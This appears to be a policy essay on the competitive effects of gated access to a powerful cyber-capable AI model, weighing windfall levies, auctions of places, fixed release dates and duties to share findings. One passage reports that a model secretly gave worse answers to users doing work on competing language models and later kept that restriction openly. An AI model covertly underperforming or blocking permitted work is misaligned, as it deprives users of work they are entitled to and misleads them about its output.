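If a developer earns $5 trillion in 2060 and world product is $268 trillion, it owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2.4 trillion and 20% of the remaining $2.3 trillion, or about $488 billion a year. Assuming a 1% chance of such profits, O'Keefe and colleagues put the expected cost of signing at about $650 million in present value, though at the 10% discount rate they cite, it should be nearer $1.1 billion. For comparison, Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave away $447 million.

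The clause wouldn't apply to the windfall from gated release. In this example a developer pays nothing until its profit passes $268 billion, while the windfall in the earlier ten-firm market was $24 million per firm. The clause also applies to developers, and CrowdStrike is their customer. Critics of the clause have raised two problems that matter for a levy too.

The first problem is that investors may prefer developers that haven't signed, because those developers keep all their profits. The more public-spirited companies would then raise less money and be less likely to succeed. A former equity analyst who writes as Larks debated this with O'Keefe in the comments on *FHI Report*, an online summary of the proposal (FHI was Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute). Larks argued that paying in shares instead of cash wouldn't help, because a company that hands over $1 billion of new shares and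 then buys back $1 billion of shares has in effect paid cash. Exempting shares sold after the signing would reassure new investors, but a start-up could then keep selling new shares until the promise covered only about 1% of the company. O'Keefe later suggested creating a special class of low-ranking shares at the signing and holding them in trust.

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, offer a simpler answer, which is that the promise binds nobody until every competitor has signed. They test it in a model of a race between developers. Each developer chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is also the chance of avoiding a disaster if it wins. More safety makes it slower. *Enmity*, *e*, measures how bad a developer thinks a rival's victory would be, from 0 (no loss at all) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). If the leader's advantage in capability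 is Δ and everyone knows it, the winner chooses:

safety = Δ / *e* (but never more than 1)

The clause makes losing less painful, because the winner gives part of the prize to causes that the losers also value to some degree. If the winner donates a share *p*, and developers think the donations are *d* times as bad as a disaster, enmity falls to:

*e* × (1 − *p*) / (1 − *p* × *d*)

For example, with Δ at 0.2 and *e* at 0.8, the winner chooses a safety level of 0.25, so the chance of disaster is 75%. If developers pledge half the prize and *d* is 0.2, enmity falls to 0.44, safety rises to 0.45 and the chance of disaster drops to 55%. Bova and colleagues find that developers often gain by signing, especially when the race is dangerous. The weakness is that the pledge binds no one unless every developer signs.

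A levy on admitted firms would have less trouble with holdouts, because the developer can make payment a condition of access. A firm could still switch to another developer that charges no levy, so the levy would have to cover every gated model of similar quality.

The other problem is enforcement. O'Keefe and colleagues worried about contractual loopholes and creative accounting, and ordinary contract law might not help much. An English court, for instance, may disregard a loss that looks like remote speculation, so a developer that broke its promise a year before its breakthrough might owe almost nothing. The court could instead order the developer to keep its promise, but it generally won't if the developer got nothing in return or has already sold the technology to an innocent buyer. Lawyers could reduce these risks by writing the contract so that the developer gets something in return,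 an agreed panel of experts values the loss, or the developer pays in shares, which courts are more willing to order a company to hand over.

A levy is easier to enforce than a promise. A tax office can collect it under a statute, or the developer can cut off access for a member that doesn't pay. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxing windfall profits might be better overall. They defend the clause partly because it needs the consent of a few companies rather than a political majority, and partly because it could send money abroad. A national government would probably spend a levy on its own firms, but many of the firms left out of Glasswing were foreign.

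### Which profits should it tax?

In the earlier ten-firm market, each admitted firm's profit rises by $36 million after it pays the developer. Of that, $24 million is windfall and the rest is the saving from the model itself. A 50% levy on the windfall should collect $12 million from each admitted firm.

The tax office can't observe the $24 million, but it can observe past profits, sales and the number of places. The table shows what happens if it bases the levy on each of these.

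| Base | Amount taxed per admitted firm | Levy per firm |
|---|---|---|
| True windfall | $24 million | $12 million at 50% |
| Profit above the past average | $36 million | $18 million at 50% |
| The same, when every firm gains $10 million from a boom | $46 million | $23 million at 50% |
| Profit above 120% of the past average, for a firm that normally earns $60 million | $24 million | $12 million at 50% |
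| The same, for a firm that normally earns $200 million | Nothing | Nothing |
| Revenue from services that use the model | $100 million | $12 million at 12% |
| Flat fee | One place | $12 million |

A levy on profit above a past average also taxes gains from the model's own usefulness and from good luck. The boom in the third row resembles the rise in security spending after the Mythos launch. The tax office could subtract the change in profit at the excluded firms, but this may remove little of the boom, because exclusion may also have reduced those firms' profit. Suppose the two admitted firms gain $72 million from the exclusion, all of it at the expense of the other eight, which lose $9 million each. With the boom, profit at each of the eight rises by only $1 million, so the subtraction lowers the tax base only from $46 million to $45 million.

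An allowance of 20% above the past average, like the one the EU gave energy companies in 2022, happens to produce the right result for the smaller firm. The larger firm gains just as much from exclusion but pays nothing, because its allowance is $40 million. For companies as large as Microsoft and Google, the allowance would exceed any windfall from a security tool.

A levy on revenue from products that used the model is easier to calculate, but someone would have to decide which products count. CrowdStrike would have owed nothing on its QuiltWorks revenue in April, because the service didn't use Mythos. A firm that passed most of its savings to its clients would pay as much as one that kept them. Firms would also have a reason not to use the model in their services, which would leave clients less safe.

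The flat fee doesn't depend on profit, so the government needn't check users' accounts and users gain nothing by hiding profit. But it charges everyone the same amount. A hospital group that would save $5 million by fixing its own systems, without taking customers from competitors, would refuse a place at $12 million. Such users need an exemption. The government would also have to monitor the developer's prices. *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) models an AI monopolist that charges one fee for access and another for use. In that model, capping either fee shifts the profit to the other.

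The fee could vary with the number of rivals still excluded. If it followed the gains in market share from the earlier example, a fee of $12 million with two firms admitted would fall to about $7 million with five, about $1 million with nine and zero with all ten. Admitted firms would still prefer their rivals to stay excluded, but would gain less from it. However, officials would need to judge how hard firms compete in each market, because a bank such as JPMorganChase probably gained very few customers from having Mythos.

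### What excess-profits taxes have shown

Governments have taxed unusual profits many times, mainly in wartime. Twenty-two countries did so early in the First World War, according to *Excess Profit Taxes* (Hebous, Prihardini and Vernon, 2022). Most compared a company's profit with its pre-war average or with a fixed return on its capital, usually between 5% and 10%. Danes called their 1915 version the goulash tax, after food exporters who had special permits to trade with Germany. Those exporters are a good parallel for admitted firms, since they profited from a permission that others lacked. But Denmark used the same two comparisons and didn't try to estimate what the permits were worth.

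These taxes raised 32% of British government revenue in 1918 and about 22% of US government receipts in 1943. British shareholders still kept part of the wartime gain, even though the tax rate reached 80%. Hebous and colleagues report that the average pre-tax return on equity in Britain rose from 10.1% before the war to 25.8% during it, while the after-tax return rose from 9.8% to 14.8%.

High rates encouraged waste. The American tax in the Second World War took 95% of excess profits, but 10% of the tax was to be repaid after the war, which made the real rate 85.5%. An extra dollar of pointless advertising therefore cost a company only 14.5 cents. Carter Glass, the Treasury secretary in 1919, had complained that the previous version rewarded wasteful spending and inflated capital. A later Treasury secretary, Fred Vinson, told Congress that "normal profits and excessive profits look alike"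 and that the formula for separating them was seriously defective. Hodge quotes both men in *The History of Excess Profits Taxes* but doesn't estimate how much investment the tax prevented. Hodge's organisation, the Tax Foundation, opposed the tax at the time.

Software companies could avoid such a tax more easily than wartime manufacturers because much of their capital is code and patents, which are hard to value and easy to move to a subsidiary in a low-tax country. Hebous and colleagues find that multinationals already report their excess profits in places that suggest they do this. The researchers propose taxing a company's worldwide profit and dividing the revenue among countries according to its sales. That would work for a permanent tax with international agreement, but it is a complicated way to tax a head start of a few months.

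The European energy levies of 2022 are the best recent evidence. After Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the EU required member states to tax the profits of oil, gas, coal and refining companies in 2022, 2023 or both. The tax was at least 33% of the part of profits that was more than 20% above the 2018 to 2021 average. Countries could substitute a similar tax of their own. By June 2024 they had collected €26.15 billion, and they expected a total of €28.66 billion, more than the €25 billion forecast at the start, according to the European Commission's *Report on Chapter III of Council Regulation (EU) No 2022/1854* (2025). Revenue varied widely by country, with Poland having collected €6.9 billion, France €67 million and Portugal €8 million.

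The windfall from AI access would be harder to measure than the gas windfall that the EU taxed. The average wholesale price of gas rose from €23 per megawatt-hour in 2018–21 to €123 in 2022, and gas producers didn't earn that increase by working harder. No published price shows how much CrowdStrike gains from having a model that Sophos lacks. The EU's levy also raised money slowly. By late 2023, governments had collected only €6.9 billion of the €16.5 billion they later reported for 2022. A delay matters less for a levy than for an antitrust case, because the government can still tax the profit after the head start is over.

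Britain's Energy Profits Levy, which began in May 2022, is an example of how wrong a forecast can be. The table uses figures released by the Scottish Government.

| | 2022–23 | 2023–24 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast in November 2022 | £7.2 billion | £10.8 billion | £8.0 billion |
| Later figure | £4.2 billion | £3.1 billion | £2.7 billion |

The levy raised about £10 billion over the three years, compared with a forecast of £26 billion. *Oil and gas revenues*, from Britain's official forecaster, the OBR, notes that the November 2022 forecast assumed very high gas prices, and prices then fell. That fall, more than avoidance, explains the shortfall. A fund for excluded firms can also shrink quickly if it depends on a windfall.

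The effect on investment is disputed. RSM UK's *Energy Price Levy continue to fall as downward trend set to break* says that last year was the first since the 1960s in which nobody drilled an exploration well in British waters, and cites a forecast that investment will fall 40% by the end of 2026. It partly blames the levy, but North Sea production was already declining. LSE's *Institute responds to potential premature removal of Energy Profits Levy* points out that British producers now face a total tax rate of 78%, the same as in Norway's part of the North Sea. The headline rate alone therefore can't explain weak investment in Britain.

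A levy is less likely to deter a security company from joining a six-month access programme than to deter an oil company from drilling, because the oil company decides years ahead and has to consider future taxes. But if the levy also taxes the savings that the model brings, some firms will use the model less or decline to join, and the flaws they would have found will stay in their software.

### Auctioning the places

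A government could auction places in advance instead of estimating the windfall afterwards, since firms' bids would reveal what access is worth to them. In the ten-firm market, a winner's profit rises by $36 million before it pays for its place, while a loser's falls by $9 million. Winning is therefore worth $45 million, and ten equal firms competing for two places would bid about that much. The auction would raise about $90 million and end the winners' financial advantage, leaving all ten firms about $9 million worse off than before the model existed.

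When the EU began its emissions trading scheme in 2005, power companies got most of their permits free. They raised electricity prices anyway, because using a permit meant giving up the chance to sell it. If a permit is worth €20 and a coal plant needs one for each megawatt-hour, the company wants an extra €20 for that electricity, which is a windfall if the permit was free. The EU later made most power companies buy their permits at auction, which moved the gain from shareholders to governments.

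The reason to auction places in an access programme is similar to the reason to auction carbon permits, although holders can't sell their places. CrowdStrike has no reason to charge clients less because its place was free, so making it pay for the place wouldn't necessarily raise its prices.

An auction may still raise little money when the seller of the goods has market power. *The Case of the Vanishing Revenues* (Krishna, 1988) models governments that auction licences to import goods made by a few foreign companies. In this model, the auction raises no revenue unless the quota is quite restrictive, because the suppliers can raise their own prices and take the gain before the government does. The developer of a gated model could do the same by charging more for admission, so a government that wanted to collect the rent would also have to control the developer's charge.

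The more serious objection is that auctions admit the wrong users. A safety gate should admit organisations that need protection and can handle the model responsibly, rather than those that can make or raise the most money from it. A rural water company might protect thousands of households with Mythos, but its revenue would barely change, so it would lose to a security company that expected to win customers. A criminal gang might bid more than either. Private profit is a particularly bad guide here because some of the profit a firm bids for comes from the harm that exclusion does to its rivals.

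Officials could exclude the gang by vetting applicants first and letting only approved ones bid. They could also reserve places for hospitals, utilities and open-source maintainers, and give small firms a discount. Each of these changes leaves less for the bidding to decide, and if officials already know who should get in, they may as well charge a fixed fee. The fee could rise with a firm's size and be zero for organisations that don't sell competing products.

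An auction also needs a limited number of places. Anthropic's programme apparently has no such limit, and a government that created one to raise revenue would deliberately worsen the competitive problem. In the ten-firm market, auctioning two places raises $90 million, while auctioning ten raises nothing because no firm has to outbid another. The treasury would then have a reason to oppose admitting more firms, even once that became safe.

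### What could the money buy?

A levy wouldn't raise enough to compensate the excluded firms. At 50% of the true windfall, the two admitted firms would pay $24 million, or $3 million for each of the eight others. Each excluded firm has lost $9 million in profit and missed a $12 million gain, so it is $21 million worse off than under general release. Even a 100% levy would give it only $6 million. The auction would give it about $11 million, which covers the lost profit but not the savings it missed.

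Preparing excluded firms for admission is probably a better use of the money than cash payments. A levy could pay for certified testers, secure logins and whatever else small firms need to pass the developer's checks. If this got all eight firms in after three months instead of six, each admitted firm's gain from the exclusion would fall from $36 million to $18 million, and clients could choose among ten companies with the model. Credits for publicly available models would help less, because those models' safeguards block most security work.

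For firms that can't be admitted safely, the fund could pay a non-profit provider to use the gated model to check their software. It could also pay people to review and repair flaws in open-source code, where thousands of reports are still pending. Open-source repairs would help admitted firms too, so they aren't really compensation, but they might prevent the most harm per dollar.

The law could reserve the money for such purposes. The EU limited how governments could spend the revenue from their energy levies, and eleven of them spent all of it on support for energy customers, especially poor households. In April 2026, Anthropic's own money went mostly to approved users instead, as usage credits for the members of Glasswing.

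## Would a fixed date for general release work?

A *fixed release date*, meaning a date set in advance on which a gated model must become generally available, would end approved users' head start, whereas a levy would only tax it. A strict date would sometimes force a developer to release a model that is still dangerous. A default date would probably work better, if the developer could extend it only by proving to an outside body that the model is still dangerous. Either kind of date needs rules against evasion, because a developer could release a weaker version on the date and keep the useful one restricted.

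No published proposal seems to set a binding date for the general release of gated AI models. The nearest precedent comes from software security, where researchers who find a flaw often give the software's maker a fixed number of days before they publish the flaw.

### What a date would do for excluded firms

In the earlier ten-firm market, setting the date three months after launch instead of six would halve each admitted firm's gain from exclusion. Firms would also have less reason to lobby for a place.

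A date also lets excluded firms plan. In April, Sophos couldn't tell its clients when it would have anything like Mythos. If Anthropic had announced general release for 1 July, Sophos could have sold contracts starting that day, and a client could have waited a few months before signing a three-year deal with CrowdStrike. Even a 30-day review could have real competitive consequences for businesses that depend on adopting new models early, according to the law firm Fenwick's *What the new AI executive order means for businesses that use AI* (2026).

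Without a fixed date, access restrictions can also outlast the reason for them. Every powerful model is dangerous to some degree, so a developer can always find a safety reason to keep one restricted, and the firms that already have access have no reason to object. Anthropic launched Glasswing without setting a date for the model's general release.

### The danger may outlast the date

How dangerous a model is depends on how many flaws remain in the world's software and how well the model's safeguards work. Anthropic couldn't have predicted either in April. If it had committed to a 1 July release and repairs had gone badly, it would still have had to release the model to everyone, including criminals, who would have known the date in advance. Gating is useful to a developer mainly because it lets the developer wait, and a binding date removes that option.

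The damage would be greater if the developer couldn't reverse the release. A developer can switch off a model it hosts, although this won't undo attacks that criminals have already prepared. It can't recall an open-weight model, and *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) adds that users can remove such a model's safeguards with further training. A fixed release date should therefore require the developer to sell access to the model, but should never require it to publish the weights.

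### Working out the best date

In principle, a developer should keep a model gated for another month if the harm this prevents is greater than the competitive loss it causes. If *h*(*t*) is the harm that criminals would do with the model in month *t*, and *c*(*t*) is the competitive loss in that month, the best time for release is when:

*h*(*t*) = *c*(*t*)

A fixed date for general release works if the harm, *h*, falls over time and *c* stays level or rises. The harm should fall as companies repair the flaws that the model can find.

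The competitive loss is the savings that society loses because eight firms in the ten-firm market can't use the model. At $2 million a month each, that comes to $16 million a month. The loss doesn't include the windfall, because the admitted firms' gain from exclusion comes entirely from the other eight, so that money only changes hands. The table assumes that the loss grows by $1 million a month, because firms would have got better at using the model. The harm figures are invented. All amounts in the table are in millions of dollars.

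| Month of gating | Competitive loss | Harm prevented if repairs are on time | Harm prevented if repairs start two months late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 80 | 80 |
| 2 | 17 | 60 | 80 |
| 3 | 18 | 44 | 80 |
| 4 | 19 | 30 | 60 |
| 5 | 20 | 20 | 44 |
| 6 | 21 | 12 | 30 |
| 7 | 22 | 7 | 20 |
| 8 | 23 | 4 | 12 |

If repairs are on time, harm and competitive loss are equal in month 5, so the developer should release the model around then. If repairs start two months late, gating is still worthwhile in month 6 but not in month 7. This delays the best release date by a little less than two months, because the competitive loss has grown in the meantime.

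A small error in the date costs little. If repairs are two months late and the developer still releases the model after month 5, it gives up a net benefit of only $9 million, from month 6. A large error costs more, and with these numbers a date that is much too early is worse than one that is much too late. If nobody repairs anything, the harm stays at $80 million a month, and releasing the model three months too early would cost $174 million on balance. If repairs are on time, keeping the model gated three months too long would cost $43 million.

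Real repairs have been slow enough for this to matter. By November, maintainers had acknowledged about seven in ten of the open-source flaws that Anthropic (2026) had reported, but had patched only about one in eight. Some of the reports were only days old, so the final share will be higher. Even a finished patch may take months to reach users. Willis (2025), of Google's flaw-hunting team Project Zero, describes an "upstream patch gap", in which the maker of a component has fixed a flaw but the companies that use the component in their products haven't yet adopted the fix. For example, a chip company may have fixed its driver while every phone with that chip is still vulnerable.

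Keeping a model gated prevents almost no further harm once criminals can download an equally good open-weight model, even if nobody has repaired anything. An equally good model that is itself gated wouldn't have this effect. If an equally good open-weight model appears in month 7 of the example, the developer should release its own at once.

### Two weeks for GPT-5.6

The preview of GPT-5.6 Sol is the closest real case of restricted access with a planned end. When it began on 26 June, OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) promised general release "in the coming weeks" but gave no date. Roytburg and Nolan reported that OpenAI planned to add customers the following week and to have people attack the model's safeguards for two more weeks. The Commerce Department's AI centre also ran further tests. A notice on OpenAI's forum, *Introducing GPT-5.6 series*, then set the release for 9 July, and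 OpenAI released the model that day, which gave the roughly 20 approved customers a head start of 13 days.

The preview probably ended quickly because its main task was small. Two weeks is enough time for testers to learn a lot about a model's safeguards, but not for the world's software companies to repair much. OpenAI also wanted to sell the model widely and had rated it below its highest level of cyber risk, so the case is weak evidence that a developer would meet a fixed release date for a model like Mythos. It is also unclear who decided that the preview could end. A White House official denied that the government had cleared the release and said the timing was up to the companies.

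The White House's June executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, refers to up to 30 days of government access before a developer releases a model to "other trusted partners". News reports, including O'Brien's, instead describe a review of up to 30 days before public release. The order's 30-day limit does not set a date for general release, so a developer could give officials access for 30 days, restrict access to selected companies for the next two years, and still comply. The order also creates no rights that an excluded firm could enforce in court.

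The limit does show that people will bargain over a date. A May draft of the order allowed the government up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). A release date would face similar pressure, and admitted firms would have a reason to ask for a late one.

### What disclosure deadlines have achieved

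Google's Project Zero looks for unknown flaws in widely used software, including software made by Google's competitors. It reports each flaw privately to the company or project that makes the software and publishes the details after a set time. This resembles a gated release, since a few people have dangerous information and use the time before publication to make it less dangerous.

Before Project Zero existed, its researchers let vendors decide when to publish flaws. Many flaws took more than six months to fix, and some were never fixed. With a 90-day deadline, most vendors fix flaws in time. The table uses figures from Google Project Zero (2019), updated to July 2025, for flaws reported since Project Zero introduced a 14-day grace period in February 2015.

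| Outcome | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Repaired within 90 days | 1,629 | 84.5% |
| Repaired in the 14-day grace period | 238 | 12.4% |
| Published without a repair | 60 | 3.1% |

The deadlines seem to have made vendors faster. One vendor's response time fell by 40% over seven years, and another doubled the frequency of its security updates. Vendors also improved early on. According to Google (2015), they met the deadline for 85% of the first 154 flaws they repaired, and for 95% of the repaired flaws that Project Zero had reported after 1 October 2014.

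These numbers are somewhat too favorable. The table leaves out flaws that vendors refused to fix, which made up 3.7% of reports between 2019 and 2021, according to Schoen (2022). Almost two thirds of the reports in those years went to Microsoft, Apple and Google, which can afford large security teams. A volunteer who maintains a small open-source project may be unable to work faster, whatever the deadline.

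When a vendor misses the deadline, Project Zero publishes the flaw anyway. It argues that publishing gives attackers little help, because a typical report covers only one part of a working attack, a skilled attacker could find something similar, and a repair usually follows soon. That argument depends on few flaws being unrepaired. A general release of Mythos would have given attackers a tool for finding thousands of flaws and combining them, so missing a repair deadline would matter far more.

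AI has also weakened the argument for long secrecy. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) explains that attackers are now more likely to find the same flaws themselves, and can work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately. Project Zero therefore plans to cut its deadline to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. In the earlier model, this means each month of secrecy now prevents less harm, which favours an earlier release.

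Vendors persuaded Project Zero to make the change gradually. They warned that some companies might stop trying if they couldn't meet the deadline, and that others might fix a minor flaw that had a deadline before a serious one that didn't. A release date for an AI model could have both effects. If Anthropic had given maintainers only two weeks before releasing Mythos, many might reasonably have given up on finishing.

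Other organisations handle deadlines differently. Under its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy*, OpenAI usually publishes a flaw only with the vendor's consent. Anthropic has had a 90-day deadline but hasn't always kept it. In June, Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* counted ten flaws that were past the deadline and still unpublished, with 168 more due within 30 days. Garrity also complained that Anthropic's many exceptions made it hard to tell when the deadline really was.

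In November, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) acknowledged that some serious flaws were overdue for disclosure and gave the software's maintainers 30 more days. It also cut the deadline for new reports to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting in January. Zorz's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026) points out that the overdue flaws had already passed a deadline three times as long as the new one. Anthropic may have had good reasons to hold them back, since publishing an unrepaired flaw can hurt people. But the episode suggests that a developer's promise to release a model by a certain date wouldn't mean much unless someone else could enforce it.

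### Releasing the model when it is safe

*Conditional release* means making a model generally available when it meets stated safety conditions, whatever the date. Özcan and colleagues propose something similar for open-weight models, with more openness when developers have shown that a model is safe. Besanson's proposed duty to publish the technical conditions for wider release would apply the idea to gated models. Anthropic did a version of this with Fable 5, which it released once it had safeguards it trusted.

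Tying release to conditions follows the danger better than setting a fixed date. But if the conditions are vague, the developer can always decide that the model hasn't met them yet. Some conditions would also reward admitted firms for delay. Suppose a model becomes generally available once vendors have repaired 90% of the serious flaws it found. An admitted firm that gains $6 million a month from other firms' exclusion could prolong that gain by repairing its own products slowly. The risk of being attacked would discourage this, but the condition should still depend on something that admitted firms don't control, such as how well the safeguards hold up in independent tests.

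An extendable default date combines the two approaches. The model becomes generally available on a set date unless the developer proves to an outside body that it is still too dangerous.

| | Fixed date | Conditional release | Extendable default date |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens if nobody acts | General release | The model stays gated | General release |
| Who must produce evidence | Nobody | Whoever wants general release | The developer, if it wants more time |
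| Main weakness | The model may still be dangerous | Release may never come | The outside body may be too cautious |

Deadlines for software flaws offer some guidance on how to write extension rules. Project Zero gave a vendor 14 extra days only if it committed to a repair within that time. Vendors repaired 238 of the 298 flaws that missed the 90-day deadline (80%) during this grace period. Outside the grace period, Project Zero made exceptions in only 10 of 2,103 cases, including the Spectre and Meltdown flaws in processors, which took 216 days. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* also allows 14 extra days if a maintainer is making progress, but lets Anthropic adjust any deadline in "extenuating circumstances". An extension rule for models should be closer to Project Zero's narrow one.

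Project Zero has abolished the grace period, partly because it now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, and can't keep negotiating with vendors about each one. An outside body would have far fewer decisions to make, since developers produce only a handful of gated models a year.

The body could grant extensions of 30 days and ask for new evidence before each one. It would need to know how many serious flaws remain unrepaired, whether the safeguards can stop criminals, and whether criminals already have an equally good model. In the example with late repairs, it should approve an extension for month 6, when gating prevents $30 million of harm and costs $21 million, and refuse one for month 7. No real body would have such exact figures, but it would only have to judge whether the harm prevented was larger than the cost.

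The body may still extend too often. If it allows a release and a hospital is attacked the next week, people will blame the body, but few will notice the business that Sophos loses during another month of restricted access. Excluded firms should therefore be able to submit evidence of what the delay costs them. The body could also make each extension conditional on admitting more firms, which would give the model to more of the admitted firms' competitors while still keeping it from criminals.

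### Releasing only a safeguarded version

A developer could meet the date by releasing a safeguarded version and keeping the unrestricted one for approved users. Anthropic's release of Fable 5 would have satisfied a simple fixed-date rule, even though it didn't end the head start over security companies. OpenAI likewise kept GPT-5.6's most sensitive abilities for approved users when it released the model generally.

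Banning safeguarded versions would be a mistake, because they let most people use a model without giving criminals its dangerous capabilities. A better rule would judge each market separately. The developer would meet the deadline for a market if the public version did that market's normal work almost as well as the restricted one. If the safeguards blocked that work, the developer would have to give every qualified competitor access to the restricted version by the same date.

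Safeguards can also block uses for commercial reasons. The AI researcher Andrew Ng complained in *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* (2026) that Fable 5 restricted work on competing language models. At first, Anthropic secretly gave worse answers to people it detected doing such work. After a backlash, it began telling them but kept the restriction. Anthropic argued that it was unsafe for others to make such advances, which Ng didn't believe. Whoever is right, a developer shouldn't be able to claim it has met a release date while blocking competitors' work on its own judgement. It should have to show the outside body what danger each restriction prevents.

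### Replacing the model with a new one

A developer could also release the old model on time and give admitted firms a better one. Suppose it produces a new model every three months and restricts each one to admitted firms for six. On the day the first model becomes generally available, admitted firms get the third. Their competitors will always be two models behind, even though the developer meets every release date.

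This could easily happen even if developers don't intend to evade the rule. In the first three days of September, OpenAI rated its forthcoming GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cyber risk and Google limited its Gemini Cyber model to vetted defenders, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026). Developers will probably keep building models that at first seem too dangerous to release.

To prevent this, a new model could inherit the release date of the one it replaces, unless the developer shows the outside body that the new model is dangerous in a way the old one wasn't. Better coding would not justify a new period of restricted access, but a new ability to attack power grids might. In that case, the developer should invite its existing users' competitors to apply from the first day, so that the new restrictions don't extend the existing users' advantage.

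### Pricing the public version out of reach

A developer could release a model to everyone at a price that hardly anyone can pay. Anthropic didn't do this with Fable 5, nor did OpenAI with GPT-5.6 Sol. Notebookcheck lists the same prices for Sol after general release as OpenAI charged during the preview.

A rule could require that the public pay no more than admitted firms did for the same use. The rule would have to count discounts. In April, a job that used 100 million input tokens and 20 million output tokens would have cost $5,000 at Mythos Preview's list price, but nothing for a Glasswing member that still had usage credits. If Anthropic had then released the model to everyone at that list price, the public would have paid more than those members did for the same job. The developer could still raise the price for everyone if its costs rose.

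A developer can limit a public version through speed as well as price. When OpenAI announced GPT-5.6, it planned to offer Sol in July on especially fast hardware from the chip company Cerebras, at up to 750 tokens per second, but only to selected customers until it had more capacity. A hardware shortage is a legitimate reason to ration speed, but a security company that can scan a client's code in an hour has an advantage over one that needs a day, even if both pay the same for the same model. A release rule should also cover speed and usage limits, and require the developer to share scarce capacity between competitors on equal terms.

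## Would a duty to share results work?

A duty to share would work well for flaws in software that many companies use, but badly for most of the other things an admitted firm finds. It would make excluded firms safer, while admitted firms would keep much of their market advantage. If CrowdStrike tells everybody about a flaw in Linux, Sophos can protect itself, but it still can't offer to search a client's code with Mythos.

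A *result-sharing duty* would require firms approved to use a gated model to share what they find or build with it. Nobody appears to have proposed a general duty of this kind for AI. Sharing is currently voluntary, so the best guides to how a duty might work are older schemes for handling software flaws and an American pesticide law.

### Four kinds of result

| Result | What an excluded firm would gain | Main risk of disclosure |
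|---|---|---|
| Flaw in shared software | A repair for its own systems | Criminals use the flaw before everyone has the repair |
| Flaw in an admitted firm's own product | Little, unless its own product has a similar flaw | Attacks on the admitted firm's customers |
| Methods and tools | Better results from whatever model it can use | Criminals get better results too |
| Commercial discovery | A chance to copy it | Firms put less effort into discoveries |

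The case for a duty to share is strongest for shared software. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use. The flaw would have let an attacker run a convincing fake of a bank's website, and every company that builds on wolfSSL needed a fix. The finder can limit the risk of disclosure by telling the maintainers before the public.

If CrowdStrike finds a flaw in its own product, the repair is no use to Sophos, which might use the news to win over CrowdStrike's customers. But knowing the type of mistake could help Sophos, because two security products that both open suspicious files may well go wrong in the same way. CrowdStrike could therefore publish a short description of the mistake once most of its customers have updated.

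Methods matter more for competition. A good harness sharply reduces false alarms, so it could greatly help a firm that has only a public model. A thief could use it too, but would still need a capable model to run it.

A duty to share results should not cover commercial discoveries. Suppose a drug company uses a restricted biology model to find a promising molecule. Publishing it might endanger nobody, and competitors would want it. But the company might well have found the molecule even if everyone had access to the model. In that case, most of the molecule's value would not come from the restriction, yet a duty to share it would take all of that value from the company.

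### What Glasswing has passed on

In April, Anthropic promised to "share what we learn so the whole industry can benefit." But its contracts with partners at first required them to keep findings inside the programme, according to Quartz (2026). Anthropic said the partners had asked for confidentiality because the findings were sensitive and they feared becoming targets.

About five weeks after the launch, Anthropic relaxed the terms to let partners share findings, tools and code with other companies' security teams, regulators, open-source maintainers and the press, as long as they follow the usual norms for responsible disclosure. But Reuters reported that partners share at their own discretion. The roughly 50 partner organisations had been exchanging information and best practices with one another since the first weeks. Outsiders couldn't get these lessons, so the exchange probably widened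 the partners' lead.

The table shows what had left the programme by early June, based on two updates from Anthropic.

| What | Who received it |
|---|---|
| Reports of about 530 serious flaws in open-source software | The software's maintainers |
| Totals and a few examples | The public |
| Reusable instructions, a harness and a tool for mapping likely targets | Trusted security teams, on request |
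| Cisco's specification for a system that evaluates code | Anyone |

Anthropic held back its partners' detailed findings until fixes were widely used, because publishing them earlier would have put users at risk. That is a good reason, but the delay left outsiders unable to check the totals. The security expert Bruce Schneier complained that Anthropic "just says 'trust us'" (Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*). Anthropic had published a ledger of its open-source reports in May but then didn't update it for about three months (Garrity (2026)).

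The harness is the most interesting item for an excluded competitor. It came from Anthropic, which loses nothing if Sophos gets better at using Claude and may gain a bigger customer. CrowdStrike has the opposite incentive because it competes with Sophos. A duty to share methods would therefore be easier to apply to the developer, which could collect effective methods from all its users and publish them without naming the source. Cisco's decision to publish its specification suggests that some approved firms will share methods without being required to.

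### The government's clearinghouse

On 14 July 2026 the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws that people find with AI. According to CNBC, officials were also using the programme to choose who gets restricted models. The Treasury manages it with help from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Pentagon. CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* reported that officials planned to search for flaws themselves with models including Mythos.

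A company reports a flaw through VINCE, a platform run by Carnegie Mellon University. Automated tools remove duplicates and rank the reports by urgency. Analysts at the university's CERT Coordination Center, which has handled software flaws since the early days of the internet, can then work with the maker of the flawed software on a repair. The clearinghouse tells the agencies and companies that run the affected software what to fix first.

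It is hard to find out what Gold Eagle has passed on. The White House (2026) said at the launch that the programme had already begun taking in and ranking flaws, but gave no figures and named no companies. Nobody appears to have published a count since. Gold Eagle coordinates repairs but doesn't order companies to make them, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026).

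Bob Costello, a former chief information officer of CISA, hopes Gold Eagle will "level the playing field" for small operators such as local governments, which often can't find flaws themselves (GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*). That would benefit excluded organisations, but only if admitted firms hand over what they find, and they have several reasons not to.

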